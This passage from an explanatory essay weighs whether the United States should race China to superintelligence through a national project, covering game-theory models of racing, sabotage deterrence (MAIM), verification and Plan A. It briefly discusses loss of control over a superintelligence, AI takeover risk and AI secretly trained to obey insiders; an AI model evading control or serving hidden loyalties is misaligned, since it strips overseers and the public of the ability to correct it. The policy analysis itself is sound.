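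Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. They argue that if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct, losing control would be both worse and more likely. An AI that can defeat the world's other armies can also defeat its owner's army. To get that far ahead of every other military and AI system, it would probably have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to replace methods of control that stop working. Competition would add to the risk by moving people and money from safety to capabilities.

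Even an obedient superintelligence would threaten democracy. The people who gave it orders would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. A rushed and secret project would also give Congress and the public little chance to set limits. To win the race, the United States would therefore have to avoid a war, keep control of the AI and preserve its own system of government. If, for illustration, it had an 80% chance of doing each, it would have only about a 51% chance of doing all three.

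This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who makes nearly all of these assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to strengthen armies gradually, who would see less to gain from a race but also less reason for a rival to start a war. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart a disarming first strike even by a superintelligence. They reply that unjustified fears of such a strike could still make governments quick to attack. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might also enter a war expecting to win. And a country falling behind might let machines make part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

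Most of these dangers come from superintelligence itself, whoever builds it. An American company close to building it would also alarm Beijing, and its executives would gain the same power over their fellow citizens. A declared national project would probably alarm Beijing more, because the American military would clearly get the result. But how much risk the project would add depends on what companies would have done without it.

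### Whether both countries could hold back

Some advocates of a race think each country is better off racing whatever the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table appears to print these last two figures in the wrong order, which would contradict their description.)

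Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, even very unreliable inspections could be enough to make holding back the better choice.

The result depends on how much a country expects to gain by racing alone. If that gain is *T* instead of 2, the country's confidence that its rival will hold back must exceed 1 / (11 − *T*).

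| Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

A president who thought sole possession of superintelligence would be wonderful, and war and loss of control unlikely, would choose a number above 10, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous winning would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

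Katzke and Futerman give another example in which racing is rational despite the danger. In it, the US government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the US does not. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will choose to build. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse that choice.

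Such an agreement would need inspections, which work best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and can do so without seeing other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the very largest datacentres and would not yet be part of the economy. This was easier to believe in December 2024, when they wrote, than it is now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on datacentres for commercial AI. The training run that led to superintelligence might look much like the one for a company's next commercial model.

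Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, which can hide their progress from rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a model of rival firms to show that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat on an agreed slowdown. Counting chips would not be enough to verify a slowdown if a country could secretly make a large advance with the chips it had already declared.

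### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. *Against racing to AGI* explains that a threatened state could use covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, and would bomb datacentres only as a last resort. If every state expected such attacks, none would try to build superintelligence and AI would advance more slowly. To make the stand-off safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states announce how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

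The threat works only if states can see how far a rival has progressed and can stop it. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for foreign governments to watch and disrupt the project. Monitoring and stopping a rival is easier while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. If training needed far fewer, a government could miss a rival's project until it was too late to stop it.

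*Against racing to AGI* adds that AI might make covert sabotage nearly impossible by improving surveillance and computer security. States could then stop a rival only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Aschenbrenner wants his project to have security strong enough to block such sabotage. That would protect American research from spies, but China would lose its mildest ways to stop the project and have to choose between war and defeat.

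A government project might take years to secure against sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that parts from existing supply chains could carry Chinese "trojan horses" into its datacentres, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. In the meantime, the United States would have announced its intention to win while its project was still easy to sabotage. Training runs also fail by accident, and officials who expected sabotage might mistake such a failure for an attack and retaliate.

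### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can lead careful teams to take large risks. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

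A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is how the US government sees a Chinese victory in Katzke and Futerman's example with the 10% and 20% risks. The higher µ is, the more the outcome depends on ability and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

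Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 don't know their own capability or each other's, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it on average and losing is worth nothing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. These cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

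Both teams would do better with complete safety, because each would then have a 50% chance of building a successful AI instead of 25%. But if both started there, either could gain by reducing safety slightly, and the other would do the same. In general, teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of µ divided by *en*, capped at 1.

The table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

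| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams always increases the risk. Extra teams usually do too, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the relative importance of capability (µ) is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

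In this model, the risk of catastrophe also depends on what teams know, and it is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If they all know, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

In the model, a merger can reduce the number of competitors without making the race much safer, because greater enmity can cancel most or all of the benefit of having fewer teams. Suppose five companies compete with an enmity of 0.5, and their governments merge them into two national projects, each of which considers the other's victory a disaster. The risk falls from 60% to 50% if no team knows its own or any other team's capability, and from 72% to 67% if each team knows only its own. If every team knows every team's capability, the risk is 67% both before and after the merger.

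These percentages are not forecasts. The model has no regulators, precautions in it always slow a team down, and teams can't make agreements. They can therefore use information about each other only to race, whereas countries with a treaty could use it to check compliance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people make more unsafe choices when they are behind. If governments react the same way, a larger American lead might make China more reckless even if it let the United States be more careful.

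### The case for a single project

American companies are already racing each other. A company two months ahead of its nearest competitor can pause for at most two months before losing its lead. If one project combined all the American laboratories and the nearest foreign rival was a year behind, the project could use most of that year to test its models and improve its methods of control. Forethought considers the period between human-level AI and superintelligence the crucial time for such a pause.

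Pooling the country's chips could lengthen the US lead by about another year, on Berg and Ho's figures. Speeding up American development could therefore reduce racing, because a country that is further ahead can slow down later with less risk of being overtaken. This is the best answer to the claim that any faster project must be more dangerous.

A single project could also be easier to protect. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help for each. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, Haydn Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, which should usually stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and states are much more dangerous opponents. Better security would also protect the lead that would let the project pause without being overtaken.

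A treaty might be easier to negotiate and enforce if the government ran the only American project. The president could stop it with an order, whereas stopping several private companies might take a new law and years in court. China would also have fewer sites to inspect and would know who was responsible if the United States cheated.

Officials could design the project with ways to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes written risk limits that would halt development if exceeded, and a way for technical staff as well as leaders to call an emergency pause. The project would have to show that it was safe to continue before each new stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe, and another would develop ways to verify a treaty.

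Her model for emergency warnings is CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly. Her proposals show that a national project need not race to AGI without any way to slow down, though she doesn't argue for centralisation.

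The project could include other countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, which he says could be more legitimate, secure and safe than a project run by one company or one state. The partnership would begin with a pilot, expand gradually, absorb the remaining Western projects and then seek agreements with adversaries.

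Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project could become a world government. That possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run the project under explicitly temporary rules. The coalition would give other countries major benefits from AGI and credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. In the race model, this could lower enmity, because a country would have less to fear from losing. But China might not believe promises from an alliance led by its main rival, and each additional member would give spies another target.

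### What centralisation could cost

Forethought doubts that a single project would use its lead well. If the government created it to beat China, a president who paused it would be abandoning its stated purpose. China might respond by merging its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently, leaving the American lead no larger. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the project without making it safer.

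The security benefit is uncertain too. A project that held all of America's best models would attract earlier and more determined attacks. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves, and they would have a strong commercial reason to meet high standards if they had to do so to stay in business.

Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies examine each other's products, publish safety research to look responsible, and can lose customers to competitors if they mistreat them. Most importantly, they limit each other's power. If the government's project were the only one, few outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had secretly trained its AI to obey them rather than the law. Without competitors, only rules would restrain the project. Congress could prohibit such training, but officials could change the rules, and a project with enormous power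 might ignore them.

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. It also rejects the argument that centralisation is inevitable and only its timing is open. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is still room for at least two projects. Self-improving AI could put the leading project far ahead of the others, but the government could require that project to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

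Intermediate arrangements are also possible. A central project might only train the basic models and test their safety, while private companies adapt the models and sell access. Or several companies could keep their own projects but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. The second arrangement would limit domestic racing without giving the government every copy of the technology.

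Barnett and Scher compare a national project with three alternatives, including a "light-touch" scenario, in which private companies keep developing AI under limited regulation, and a "halt" scenario, in which countries agree to stop dangerous AI development.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
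| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt. The researchers credit a national project with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but not with reducing the risk of losing control. Someone who expected a project to use its lead for a long pause would rate it better.

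### Plan A, with dozens of companies

In *AI 2040*, Larsen and colleagues recommend spreading development across many companies instead. They don't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. Even if the winner could control its AI, a handful of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Their "Plan A" tries to avoid both dangers by combining public research with a deal between the United States and China. Dozens of companies would develop AI, but slowly enough to delay superintelligence until 2040. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

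*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a plan in which each country regulates its own companies and everyone can check what the others are doing. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large datacentres that governments could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacentre. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the public ones.

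If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since signing. Each country's rival would hold kill switches for its new datacentres, or the new datacentres would be built on neutral ground, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A country could then destroy its rival's datacentres without killing anyone or bombing the rival's territory. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of MAIM. Agreeing in advance on what each side may destroy is meant to avoid some of the problems with sabotage.

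Plan A increases the number of teams and how much they know about each other, which usually makes the race more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It can only be safer if governments stop companies from choosing their own level of safety. If these controls failed while the research stayed public, dozens of well-informed companies could start racing at once. The threat to destroy compute is meant to prevent this, so the plan depends on working kill switches and leaders willing to use them.

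Critics also doubt the plan's politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedure for deciding which training methods to ban. Under the plan, countries learn what the others are doing and then bargain, so the most powerful ones get their way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in the story, although other countries follow their own interests and sometimes try to thwart it.

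A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement noticed that the US government never simply takes over the companies. The reader argued that if voters disliked AI companies and feared superintelligence, a candidate who promised a takeover could win more support than rivals with more complicated plans. The reader also doubted that a government worried enough to make a deal with China would leave superintelligence in private hands. On this view, the fear that makes Plan A possible might produce a national project instead. Plan A and a national project could also be combined if both governments took over their companies and then agreed to slow down.

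### The assumptions that decide the answer

A calculation with invented numbers shows why reasonable people disagree. Suppose regulated companies that compete with one another carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. A single national project would cut this to 10% if it used its lead to slow down, but leave it at 20% if it raced on. Either way, the project would add six percentage points of risk through war or dictatorship. The project would therefore lower the total risk only if it had more than a 60% chance of slowing down, because only then would the expected reduction exceed the six points added.

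Suppose China merges its own laboratories in response and the American lead shrinks, so that slowing down removes only five points of risk. The project would then increase total risk even if it were certain to slow down. If the project instead included allies and reassured China, and so added only two points rather than six, it would reduce total risk as long as *q* was above 20%. China's response can therefore matter more than how well the Americans run their project.

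The case for a single project also depends on how hard it is to control AI. The ability to stop everyone at once is much more valuable if control is very hard. If it is fairly easy, a pause prevents few disasters, and the concentration of power becomes the main reason to prefer several companies. Forethought's researchers put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and admit that a higher risk of AI takeover could change their conclusion. The case for a single project would also be stronger if the companies were impossible to regulate or protect, because the risk without one would then be higher than 20%.

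American leaders' statements so far suggest that *q* is low. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If a project began with that purpose, leaders would find it hard to justify a six-month pause. They might find it much easier if the project began after an accident had frightened both Washington and Beijing, and China would then have less reason to see the project as a bid for dominance.
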